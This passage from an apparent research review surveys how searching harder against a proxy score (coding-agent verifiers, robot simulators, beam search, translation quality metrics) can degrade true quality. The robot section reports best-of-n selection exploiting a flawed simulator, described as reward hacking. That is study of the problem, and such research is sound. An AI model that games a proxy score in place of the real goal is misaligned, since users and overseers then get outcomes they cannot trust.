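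Recent coding agents mostly improve or level off as verifiers choose among more attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier in *SWE-World* (2026) raised the share of issues fixed from 55.0% with one attempt to 68.2% with eight, improving at every step. An older verifier choosing among the same attempts levelled off at around five attempts and reached 59.4%. With 32 attempts, verifiers improved the models in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) by up to 7.9 points, and the largest of them by 4.5.

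In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), Qwen3-32B made 16 attempts at each issue. A random attempt was right 22.6% of the time. Choosing by model-written tests raised this to 33.6%, and choosing by a list of criteria drawn up for each issue raised it to 40.6%. Both are well below the 51.4% that a perfect choice would give, which is the share of issues with at least one right attempt.

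A strict verifier can make results worse because it also rejects correct work. Iyengar found that with a single attempt per issue, discarding fixes that a verifier scored below 0.5 cut the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. With no second attempt, every correct fix the verifier rejected was lost. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more.

The pools in these agent experiments are too small to rule out a fall in performance with larger pools, but most of the benefit seems to come early. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, examined 185 sets of scored answers and found that the median accuracy curve was within about three points of its best value by n = 10. They warn against choosing the highest point on a measured curve, since it may be highest by chance.

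### Robot actions chosen with a flawed simulator

A simulator lets a robot test actions before taking one. If the simulation is slightly wrong, a larger search has more chances to find an action that works only in the simulation.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied this with a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. They tested it on 60 simulated cases of handling objects near obstacles and human hands. At each decision the model proposed n short action sequences, with n from 1 to 75. The verifier simulated each sequence for five steps and scored it on safety and progress, weighted equally. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence, then repeated the process.

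The researchers deliberately introduced one of three errors into the verifier's simulator: noise of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly, or an arm that responded too strongly. The environment in which the robot acted was also simulated, but it had none of these errors.

| | n = 1 | n = 75, flawed simulator | n = 75, perfect simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
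| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Safety rule broken | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

More search still helped overall. Averaged over the three errors, search with the flawed simulators achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion, but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

The reversals appear in smaller groups of tasks, which the researchers picked after seeing the results because they showed the effect. In the hardest tasks near human hands, with an over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75 (41 of 50 episodes against 35), a difference that could easily be chance. The drop persisted with 18 repetitions of each task instead of ten, from 77% to 64%, but this is still a group chosen for showing the effect.

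This group is also not a clear case of over-optimisation, because the average predicted reward fell too. That would be impossible with one fixed set of candidates, but a robot makes a series of decisions, and each choice affects the situations it faces next. Obstacle-avoidance tasks with noisy positions fit the definition better. Between n = 30 and n = 75, predicted reward rose from 0.182 to 0.202, the reward for the same actions in the accurate simulator fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217, and the number of episodes completed safely fell from 16 to 10 out of 50.

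#### Missed unsafe choices

A verifier can select an unsafe action in two ways. It may predict the violation but select the action anyway because it has a high progress score, which can happen even with a perfect simulator. It may also fail to predict the violation, a false positive that Khattar and colleagues call a missed unsafe choice. A rule that discards every action predicted to be unsafe cannot prevent this second error.

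To count these choices, the researchers applied such a rule to saved decisions from the runs with noisy positions. Missed unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Part of this increase may come from the counting method, because the researchers left out 268 decisions where the rule rejected all five candidates. With 75 candidates, at least one always looked safe. The two errors in the arm's response also produced more missed choices as the number of candidates grew, from 17 to 50 for one and from 16 to 42 for the other, and those counts do not have this problem.

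#### Two attempted remedies

Khattar and colleagues first tried soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. They fixed n at 75. At the best setting for each error, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% with the weak arm, from 47.8% to 52.2% with the strong arm, and from 44.5% to 45.8% with noisy positions. Violations fell in all three cases. But the best setting differed between errors, and the researchers chose it using the same episodes on which they reported the gains, so the gains are probably overstated. Two of the results exceed the perfect simulator's 49.8%. Chance may explain some of that, and the perfect simulator looks only five steps ahead, so the action it scores highest is not always the best one for the whole task.

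The other remedy was to recalibrate the weights on safety and progress for each error. In the group of tasks near human hands, this raised safe completion at n = 75 to 86%, with violations at 4%. Across all the cases not used to fit the weights, the benefit almost disappeared:

| Simulator error | Safe completion, original and refitted weights | Violations, original and refitted weights |
|---|---|---|
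| Arm too strong | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |
| Arm too weak | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Noisy positions | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |

For noisy positions, the researchers fitted and tested on the same cases, and violations still rose. The fitted weight on safety was zero, so the selection step ignored predicted violations.

#### An accurate simulator with a learned score

Over-optimisation can occur even with a perfect simulator if the system scores the simulator's predictions badly. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) gave simulated robots an exact simulator but trained the scorer on preferences between pairs of short clips. The planner started from a policy that imitated demonstrations, tried variations on its actions, and favoured those with high scores. Searching harder cut true performance by up to 76%, although the scorers agreed with 75% to 97% of held-out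 preference labels.

On a drawer-opening task, the imitating policy succeeded in all ten runs. Under harder search with a scorer trained on 300 human comparisons, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. With a verifier trained on 500 artificial comparisons, best-of-n selection among 16 or more actions also did worse than taking a single random variation. With 2,000 comparisons instead of 500, harder search no longer hurt performance on the drawer task, but it still cut the true score on a plate-sliding task from 977 to 319.

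## Searching harder for the most probable output

In beam search, the proxy score is the generating model's own probability. For years, machine translation systems searched for the most probable output, although searching more thoroughly often made the translations worse. In some systems, the most probable translation of a typical sentence contained no words.

### How beam search works

A model writes one token at a time until it produces an end marker, which is also a token. An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. No system can compare every output. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of 20 words or fewer than atoms in the observable universe.

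Beam search therefore keeps only the most probable outputs at each step, up to the beam width. Finished outputs stay in the beam and compete with unfinished ones, and the search stops when the most probable output in the beam is finished. The table shows an invented model translating the German sentence "Der Hund schläft". "Empty" means the end marker came first.

| Step | Width 1 keeps | Width 2 keeps | Width 3 keeps |
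|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The (50%) | The (50%), A (30%) | The (50%), A (30%), empty (12%) |
| 2 | The dog (30%) | The dog (30%), A dog (15%) | The dog (30%), A dog (15%), empty (12%) |
| 3 | The dog is (15%) | The dog is (15%), The dog sleeps (10.5%) | The dog is (15%), empty (12%), The dog sleeps (10.5%) |
| Output | The dog is sleeping (7.5%) | The dog sleeps (10.5%) | Empty (12%) |

Width 1 commits to "is" and cannot go back when "sleeping" and "asleep" then split its probability. Width 2 also keeps "sleeps", which leads to a more probable sentence. Wider beams usually find more probable outputs in this way, because a less probable word can begin a more probable sentence. (Occasionally a wider beam does worse, because an extra partial output pushes out the one that would have won.)

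A beam width of 3 also keeps the empty translation. Its probability stays at 12%, while the probabilities of the other candidates shrink with every added word. The remaining 88% is spread over many non-empty translations, none of which reaches 12%.

### Why translations got worse

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested different beam widths on eight language pairs. They measured quality with BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a human reference. For almost every pair, quality fell when the beam was wider than the best width, which ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) notes that Cohen and Beck found the same decline in image captioning and summarisation.

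The decline was surprising because older, phrase-based translation systems had benefited from beam widths of 100 to 500. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, traced the decline to short outputs. A wider beam is more likely to keep an early end marker, so some candidates finish sooner. The search then compares finished candidates by probability, which favours the shortest. Phrase-based systems avoided this because they stopped only after covering the whole input.

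BLEU penalises short translations, so part of the fall comes from the metric. In Yang and colleagues' Chinese–English tests, translations at beam width 5 were 87% as long as the references, which alone cuts BLEU by 14%. But translation quality also falls, since a translation that is much too short must leave something out.

Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found another cause in the training data. In two standard datasets, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the translations were largely copies of the source sentence. When they replaced 1% of the translations in clean data with copies, BLEU fell by 3.3 points at beam width 20. Replacing 10% cut BLEU by more than half at every width they tested except width 1.

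A copy starts with an improbable word, because translations rarely begin in the source language. After about three copied words, though, the model gives further copying a probability close to 1. A narrow beam drops the copy at the first word, while a wide one keeps it long enough for its probability to overtake those of the other candidates. With clean training data, BLEU rose as the beam widened. Yang and colleagues object that copies occur only in European-language datasets, whereas the decline also occurs in others. Copying therefore cannot fully explain the decline, but it can make it much worse.

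### The most probable translation is often empty

Stahlberg and Byrne found the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Adding a token always lowers an output's probability, so their exact search can safely abandon any partial output that is already less probable than the best finished one.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Sentences where it missed the most probable output | Empty translations |
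|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1 | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for just over half the sentences, and for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. With a larger, highly tuned model, it was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) distinguishes search errors, where the system misses the highest-scoring translation, from model errors, where the model gives a worse translation a higher score. Beam search produces good translations partly because its search errors keep it from returning worse translations that the model scores highest. Even with a beam width of 100, it missed the most probable output for 53.6% of sentences.

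The most probable translations can still be too short when empty ones are ruled out. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter of the source's length, many of the most probable ones were still less than half its length. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) gives an example in which the empty output ranked first and the best of the top ten translations ranked tenth.

### A flawed model or the wrong target

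Stahlberg and Byrne blame the model, which they say fails to account for whether a translation conveys the meaning of the source. If they are right, better training should eventually make exact search safe.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even a perfect model's most probable output can be bad. Suppose a share ε of the training examples comes from a set of 10 bad outputs and the rest come from a set of N good ones, with all outputs in a set equally likely. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly gives each bad output a probability of ε/10 and each good one (1 − ε)/N. If a short sentence has 20 good translations, the good ones are the most probable as long as ε is below a third. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ possible good abstracts, ε would have to be below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. One bad example in a trillion is then enough to make a bad output the most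 probable, although random sampling would almost never return a bad one.

According to this argument, probability is a flawed target because it measures how often a particular wording occurs, and when there are many good wordings, each one is rare. The argument also explains why long sentences and open-ended requests suffer most.

Some search can still help. In another of Yoshida and colleagues' examples, each word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A typical sample has about ten misspellings, but the most probable story has none. Searching for probable text removes scattered errors like these, which may be why moderate beam widths improve translations before wider ones harm them.

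Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, also blame the target, and they work out what narrow beam search is good at instead. They show that width-1 search gives the exact solution to a different problem, which is to maximise

log p(y) − λ Σₜ (uₜ − minimum uₜ)²

when λ is very large. Here p(y) is the output's probability and uₜ is the surprisal of token t, the negative logarithm of its probability. The penalty grows whenever the output uses a token much less probable than the best one available at that step. A similar formula covers wider beams. Meister and colleagues link this to a theory in psycholinguistics that people prefer sentences whose information is spread evenly.

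In their tests, plain beam search scored 36.4 BLEU at width 5, 32.8 at width 100 and 14.7 at width 500. Adding penalties for high or uneven surprisal kept BLEU close to 36 even at width 500. This shows that what the search maximises matters, but it is weaker evidence for the theory about evenness. The penalties also discourage short outputs, because an early end marker is usually far less probable than the best next word. Correcting for length alone kept BLEU above 35 at width 500.

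### What the corrections fix

The most common correction is length normalisation, which divides an output's log-probability by its length. On about half of Stahlberg and Byrne's test set, it raised the BLEU of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 and brought translations to roughly the right length. But ordinary width-10 search without it scored 37.0. In Koehn and Knowles's tests, normalisation moved the best width to between 30 and 50 for almost all language pairs, and quality still fell beyond that. Normalisation also does not correct for copies, because they are about as long as real translations.

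Probability is a much better guide among outputs of the same length. When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to the length of the human reference, it scored 37.9, higher than beam search. A deployed system has no reference, but Yang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the right length from the source sentence, and rewarded each word up to that length. Their best version scored 35.8 BLEU at beam widths around 15 and 36.2 at widths around 40.

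Changing the training objective goes further. Ordinary training makes all valid translations share a total probability of 1, so each gets less when there are more. In *Jam or Cream First?*, Stahlberg and Kumar (2022) instead trained a model to judge separately whether each token is a valid continuation, so several translations can score close to 1 at once. For German–English, exact search scored 39.1 BLEU with this model and 23.7 with an ordinary one.

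Exact search was still 0.2 to 2.3 points worse than width-4 search across the six translation directions tested. The result also depends on how strongly training penalises alternative tokens. With a stronger penalty, the most probable translations were again too short.

### Is this the same as over-optimisation of a reward model?

The decline fits the definition of over-optimisation, with the model's own probability as the proxy score and BLEU as the evaluation score. In one experiment, Ott and colleagues randomly sampled up to 10,000 translations of each sentence and picked the most probable, which is best-of-n selection by that proxy. BLEU eventually fell as n grew, so the problem does not depend on beam search. Short outputs explain little of this fall, since BLEU's length penalty changed by only about 1% between 300 and 10,000 samples.

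The causes differ, however. A reward model goes wrong where its predictions are poor, but a generating model's probabilities can be exactly right and still be a bad guide to quality. More training data would therefore not necessarily fix the second problem.

The bias is also known to favour short outputs, so a simple correction for length removes most of the damage. A learned reward model's errors may not follow such a pattern.

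Beam search and exact search are also deterministic, and can return outputs that random sampling would rarely produce. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, for which the empty translation had a probability of about 0.04%, roughly five times that of "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." Best-of-n would need about 1,900 samples for an even chance of drawing the empty translation, whereas exact search always returns it. Exact search therefore has a KL divergence of 7.9 nats from the sampling distribution, about the same as best-of-n with 7,400 candidates.

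### Large language models

Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions from three versions of LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters. That response was empty for 70.7% of instructions with the original model, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, the latter two being versions fine-tuned on complete answers. Fine-tuning therefore made empty responses less common, but Guanaco's most probable response was often a piece of the prompt, which a correction for length would not prevent.

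Most users never see this, because few systems search that hard. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that beam widths of 2 to 5 are usually enough and that sampling is now more common for open-ended text. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey, recommends beam search mainly for tasks with a fairly predictable output length, such as translation. *Salute the Classic* (2024), which revisits Koehn and Knowles's challenges with translators built on Llama 2, suggests that the beam-search problem may not apply to large language models. That is plausible for translation at ordinary beam widths, but Yoshida and colleagues' results show that it is not true for exact search on open-ended requests.

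More recent evidence comes from Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, who applied beam search to whole reasoning steps. At width k, the system wrote k continuations of each of k partial solutions and kept the best k of the resulting k². It scored them either by the model's own perplexity, a measure of average probability per token, or by a process reward model, which estimates whether a step is correct. The table shows accuracy on 5,975 questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and medicine:

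| Model | Scored by own perplexity, width 1 → 4 | Scored by process reward model, width 1 → 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

Choosing outputs by perplexity never helped noticeably and may have hurt Llama and Mistral. Those two drops are uncertain, because the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. The difference between the scorers at that width is clearer, at 11 points for Llama and 13 for Mistral. Perplexity averages over tokens, so it doesn't automatically favour short outputs, and any drop here probably has a different cause from the drop in translation.

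Dalal and colleagues attribute the falls to random noise in the scores. They calculate that wider search does harm once the highest-scoring wrong candidate is expected to outscore the right one, but this mistakes an inflated winning score for a worse choice. They assume independent Gaussian errors of equal variance, and Gui and colleagues proved that with such errors, extra candidates never lower average quality in a single selection. If the falls are real, perplexity's errors must depend on whether a step is right. For example, fluent but wrong reasoning might get high scores.

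## Decoding with translation quality metrics

Because probability proved a poor guide to translation quality, researchers began choosing translations with automatic quality metrics. The most accurate of these are neural networks trained on human ratings. Choosing translations by such a metric reliably raises their scores on that metric, but human judges often see a much smaller improvement, or none.

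### Choosing among three translations

Suppose a system translates the German sentence "Der Zug fährt um halb neun", which means that the train leaves at 8:30. ("Halb neun" is literally "half nine", a common trap for English speakers.) It samples three candidates, with invented scores:

| Candidate | Similarity to the other two | Average similarity | QE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The train leaves at 8:30. | 0.6 (B), 0.5 (C) | 0.55 | 0.85 |
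| B. The train leaves at half past nine. | 0.6 (A), 0.9 (C) | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| C. The train departs at half past nine. | 0.5 (A), 0.9 (B) | 0.70 | 0.65 |

MBR decoding returns B, which has the highest average similarity to the other candidates. Those candidates stand in for a human reference translation, so any metric that compares a translation with a reference can measure the similarity. The method works well when a model's mistakes differ between candidates, because a mistranslation that appears in only one candidate lowers that candidate's average similarity. Here B is selected because another candidate shares its mistake, which raises B's average.

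QE reranking returns A, the correct translation. A QE model predicts a candidate's quality from only the source sentence and that candidate, so a mistake doesn't score higher for being common among the candidates. But if the model overrates a bad candidate, the other candidates don't lower its score.

QE reranking is ordinary best-of-n, since each candidate's score doesn't depend on the other candidates. In MBR decoding, every new candidate also serves as a stand-in reference, so it changes the scores of all the others and makes the averages more precise. Drawing more candidates therefore improves the proxy itself as well as widening the search, so the calibration-curve results for best-of-n do not apply directly. MBR also takes more computation. With 128 candidates, it needs about 16,000 comparisons, while QE reranking needs 128 scores.

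### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term "metric interference" for evaluating a system with the same metric that helped produce its outputs, or with a related one. Part of the problem is the optimizer's curse, which inflates the selected output's score. A common precaution is to select with one metric and evaluate with another, but this removes the inflation only if the two metrics make unrelated errors.

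The normal-distribution model from earlier shows how much shared errors matter. With 100 candidates, the winner's average quality was 1.77, and the proxy score overstated it by the same amount. Suppose a second metric is equally noisy and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first metric's errors. It then overstates the winner's quality by half as much, 0.89, for a measured improvement of 2.66. If the errors were uncorrelated, the measured improvement would average the true 1.77.

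Neural metrics probably do share errors, because their developers use similar networks and similar human ratings. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested this with 17 metrics. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 128 translations of each sentence, and each metric in turn chose one. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. The table gives averages over 14 language pairs for two neural metrics, MetricX and XCOMET-XXL, and for chrF, which counts matching strings of characters:

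| Translations chosen by | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 50.4 |
| MBR with chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 58.6 |

Each metric gave its best score to the translations selected with it. The two neural metrics also scored translations selected with the other well above greedy decoding, while chrF scored both sets far below it. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the neural metrics or chrF is right, because the neural metrics may share errors and chrF penalises good translations that are worded differently from the reference.

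### An early warning from human ratings

Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) had already tested this with human judges in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*. They compared beam search with several ways of choosing from a larger pool of candidates, up to 200 for reranking and 50 for MBR. One method reranked candidates using only COMET-QE, a QE model. Another, tuned reranking, used a weighted sum of four QE models' scores and the translation model's own probability. The researchers set the weights on separate data to maximise COMET, a neural metric that, unlike the QE models, uses a reference translation.

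Annotators rated the translations from 1 to 5. The large models were winning entries from a 2019 competition, and the researchers trained the small ones on about 200,000 examples each.

| Method | Large model, English–German | Large model, English–Russian | Small model, English–German | Small model, English–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Reranking by COMET-QE alone | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
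| Tuned reranking | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.05 |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 4.05 |

Reranking by COMET-QE alone raised the COMET score but lowered the human rating in all four settings, though the human rating fell by only 0.01 in one. A team that relied on COMET would have adopted a method that made its translations worse. In a closer check of the English–Russian translations, expert annotators found 80 critical errors with COMET-QE reranking and 49 with beam search.

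Tuned reranking did better than beam search in all four settings, and MBR did better in three. The improvements were statistically significant only for the small models, except that the experts also found a significant improvement from tuned reranking in English–Russian. They rated MBR slightly below beam search in English–German. Choosing by a neural metric can therefore improve translations, but COMET scores could not be used to distinguish the methods that helped from the one that did harm.

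### When single metrics stopped helping

Kovacs and colleagues' human evaluation was larger, and its results were less favourable to single metrics. It covered translation from English into German, Hausa, Hindi, Malayalam and Swahili, and from Chinese into English, with 400 passages per language pair. Raters marked every error and its severity, which gave each translation a penalty between 0 and 25. The same person rated all translations of a passage, so differences between strict and lenient raters could not favour one method.

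MBR decoding and QE reranking with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In four cases, the chosen translations were significantly worse than the greedy ones: MetricX for Chinese–English, MetricX-QE and IndicCOMET for English–Malayalam, and AfriCOMET-QE for English–Swahili. These translations had scored significantly better on other neural metrics, so evaluating with a different metric did not reveal the drop in quality.

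In one example, a customer calls a shop to ask whether an order has been sent. The Chinese source says that the seller replied "not yet" and could ship it in the afternoon. MBR with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a fluent but wrong translation, in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock yet. In Chinese–English user reviews, choosing by MetricX cut the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because MetricX doesn't use the source sentence, so a fluent mistake that appears in many candidates looks like agreement, as in the train example.

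#### Averaging ranks over several metrics

The researchers also chose translations using several metrics at once. Each metric ranked the 128 candidates, and the system returned the candidate with the best average rank. Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids the problem that metrics have different scales.

The most successful version combined the neural and word-matching metrics whose licences allow commercial use. It significantly outperformed greedy decoding overall (p < 0.001) and had the best human scores in every language pair except English–Hindi. Kovacs and colleagues think combining metrics works because different metrics overrate different bad translations. In the shop example, COMET22 and the QE model CometKiwi23-XXL both gave the out-of-stock translation a low score, and the combinations did not select it.

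The evidence for the combination is fairly strong, since it comes from 2,400 passages and from human raters instead of another metric. However, only one person rated each translation, and all the candidates came from one model.

#### Why earlier studies found a benefit

These results conflict with earlier human evaluations. Kovacs and colleagues cite several studies that found people preferred translations chosen by a single metric. One of these, Freitag et al. (2022), shares an author with their paper. Kovacs and colleagues considered three explanations for the difference.

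The metrics might have been less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as speech transcripts and social media posts, but the results showed no clear pattern by type of text. A poor choice of metrics also seems an unlikely explanation. In most cases, the metrics left out of the human evaluation agreed with the raters no better than those included, although this comparison was possible only on translations that the raters had already seen.

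Their preferred explanation is that translation models have improved. If a model's ordinary output is clumsy, selecting outputs with a metric that rewards fluency can make the translation better. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and raters scored them above the professional reference translations in all six language pairs. This left little room to improve fluency, so the loss in accuracy could outweigh the gain.

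Fernandes and colleagues' results fit this explanation. MBR raised human ratings by 0.11 and 0.13 points for their small models, but changed them by only −0.01 and 0.04 for the large ones. However, the small and large models translated different texts and produced their candidates in different ways, so the comparison is confounded. A proper test would use the same metrics to select translations from weak and strong models on the same sentences, and have humans rate the results.

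### What interference does to individual scores

System averages can hide which translations a metric overrates, so Pombal and colleagues looked at individual sentences. They used Tower-v2, a translation model, with pools of 20 candidates. They reported the English–Chinese results in most detail because the effects were strongest there.

The first comparison was between greedy translations from a model's 70-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions, where no metric had influenced the choice. COMET and chrF agreed on which translation was better for more than 70% of sentences. The second comparison was between the smaller model's greedy translations and those it produced under MBR with COMET. Agreement fell to about 63%, and for roughly a third of sentences the COMET score rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost two points on average. Normally, when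 two systems differ by that much, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time.

Selecting translations with BLEURT, another neural metric, inflated COMET scores in the same way, but by less. The researchers also found, again in English–Chinese, that COMET rated COMET-selected translations too highly compared with human scores.

Language models that act as judges have the same problem. In Chinese–English translation, using the judge Prometheus 2 to choose outputs raised its own average rating from 3.54 to 4.06, but lowered COMET from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. Evaluating with a language-model judge instead of a trained metric therefore doesn't avoid the problem if the same judge also chose the outputs.

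#### Correcting the scores

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use the interfering metric, here COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
3. For the system that did use COMET, replace each COMET score with the model's prediction.

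The prediction estimates the COMET score a translation would normally get, given its scores on the other metrics. Those scores may be inflated too, but usually by less.

MINTADJUST was tested on a Tower-v2 entry in the 2024 competition of WMT, an annual machine translation conference. The entry used MBR with COMET and came first by automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs studied, but not by human judgement. The test measured how closely each method's comparisons between this entry and its rivals matched the human ones, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. MINTADJUST and uncorrected COMET both scored 0.828. When only the strongest rivals were included, MINTADJUST scored 0.685 and COMET 0.678.

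The correction in this main test is very small. A version that learned from all the other systems and used only reference-based metrics reached 0.866, but it was the best of many versions tried on the same data. None of the four other metrics tested produced a more accurate ranking than COMET.

### The WMT25 rankings

The 2025 WMT competition shows how far automatic and human rankings can differ. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published the automatic results first, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, and warned that these results might favour systems that used MBR or QE reranking. For most language pairs, their combined score, AutoRank, averages three neural metrics and two language-model judges. The best system scores 1, and higher scores are worse.

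The human results followed in Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. The table compares the two for Japanese–Chinese, giving each system's position among the 18 AI systems that people evaluated:

| System | Selection by MBR or QE | Position by AutoRank | Position by human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | None listed | 1 | 4 |
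| In2x | MBR | 2 | 10 (tied) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 3 | 1 |
| Kaze-MT | QE | 4 | 9 |
| Algharb | MBR and QE | 5 | 2 |
| CommandA-WMT | MBR | 8 | 7 |
| NTTSU | MBR | 9 | 14 |
| Claude 4 | None | 10 | 3 |

Three of the five systems with a selection step fell by at least five places, but Algharb rose by three. Claude 4, which had no selection step, rose by seven. The warning was justified for some systems, but a selection step alone does not predict how a system will fare with human judges.

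Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall in the human evaluation. The findings paper's conclusion links Shy-hunyuan-MT's lower human results to metric bias in MBR. A more plausible cause, given in the paper's discussion of the results, is that the developers trained the system to score well on XCOMET-XXL and a language-model judge. The result is therefore an example of metric interference, but not of over-optimisation by a selection step.

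Kaze-MT is a purer case of selection because its developers did no training. The system draws 512 translations from ordinary Qwen 2.5 models and combines the rankings of three QE models, two of which are closely related to metrics in AutoRank. It fell from 4th in AutoRank to 9th in the human evaluation, which suggests that AutoRank overrated it. But human raters didn't score translations from the same models without selection, so the drop doesn't show whether selection made the translations better or worse.

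#### Comparisons with the original models

Two entries can be compared with the models they were built from, because people rated those models too. CommandA-WMT is Cohere's Command A with further training, step-by-step reasoning and MBR over 20 candidates. People rated both models in seven language pairs where AutoRank used neural metrics. AutoRank improved in all seven, and the human score improved in five. The human score fell from 86.8 to 85.6 out of 100 in Czech–German and from 74.0 to 34.6 in English–Egyptian Arabic.

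Laniqo's developers started from EuroLLM-9B and added further training, retrieved examples, and selection with quality metrics. In English–Italian, Laniqo had a much better AutoRank than EuroLLM-9B (7.6 against 15.2, where lower is better), but human evaluators scored it significantly lower (53.4 against 56.6). Neither comparison isolates the effect of selection, because both teams also retrained their models.

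The Egyptian Arabic results show that different metrics can miss the same error. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and QE metrics would probably miss this because they usually have no information about which language variety the user wants. Human evaluators gave the four systems with the best AutoRank less than 4 points out of 100. GPT-4.1 received 77.0, the highest human score for any AI system, although nine of the evaluated systems had a better AutoRank. Optimising translations further for these metrics would not correct the dialect.

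### Does choosing from more candidates make translations worse?

Most of this evidence compares selection at one pool size with greedy decoding or beam search, so it cannot show whether quality starts to fall as the pool grows. These baselines also don't show quality with a pool of one, because MBR then returns a random sample. Fernandes and colleagues note that a single sample should not be expected to beat ordinary decoding. Human ratings might therefore rise steadily from 1 to 128 candidates and still be no better than for greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues used 128 candidates throughout, so their result is compatible with ratings rising, levelling off or falling as the pool grows.

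Pombal and colleagues tried pools of 20 and 50 candidates and reached similar conclusions about interference, but two sizes are too few to show how the effect changes as the pool grows. Fernandes and colleagues tested more sizes, up to 200 candidates for reranking and 100 for MBR, but measured the results only with BLEU and COMET. For the large models, BLEU, which is based on word matches, got worse as the pool grew. This is weak evidence of worse translations, because in English–German, tuned reranking cut BLEU from 36.0 to 34.3, yet people rated its translations slightly higher than those from beam search.

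Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Quit While You're Ahead*. They wanted to make selection faster. Their method, QUIT, generates eight candidates at a time and stops when the best proxy score has varied by no more than 0.001 over a window of 32, 64 or 128 candidates. They compared its results with those from the full 512 candidates, using three translation models on the WMT24 and WMT25 test sets.

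Stopping MBR after the first stable window of 32 cut the average time per passage from 55 seconds to 13 and barely changed most automatic scores. Scores fell most for Qwen3, the weakest of the three models.

QE reranking gave a different result. The table shows the scores for Hy-MT2, the strongest model, on WMT24. The proxy score comes from CometKiwi-22. The judge is a language model that counts errors, so its scores are better when they are closer to zero.

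| Search stops after | Proxy score | xCOMET | ChrF++ | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stable window of 32 | 0.829 | 0.881 | 48.8 | −2.03 |
| A stable window of 64 | 0.832 | 0.882 | 48.5 | −2.06 |
| A stable window of 128 | 0.834 | 0.882 | 48.2 | −2.16 |
| All 512 candidates | 0.837 | 0.880 | 47.7 | −2.37 |

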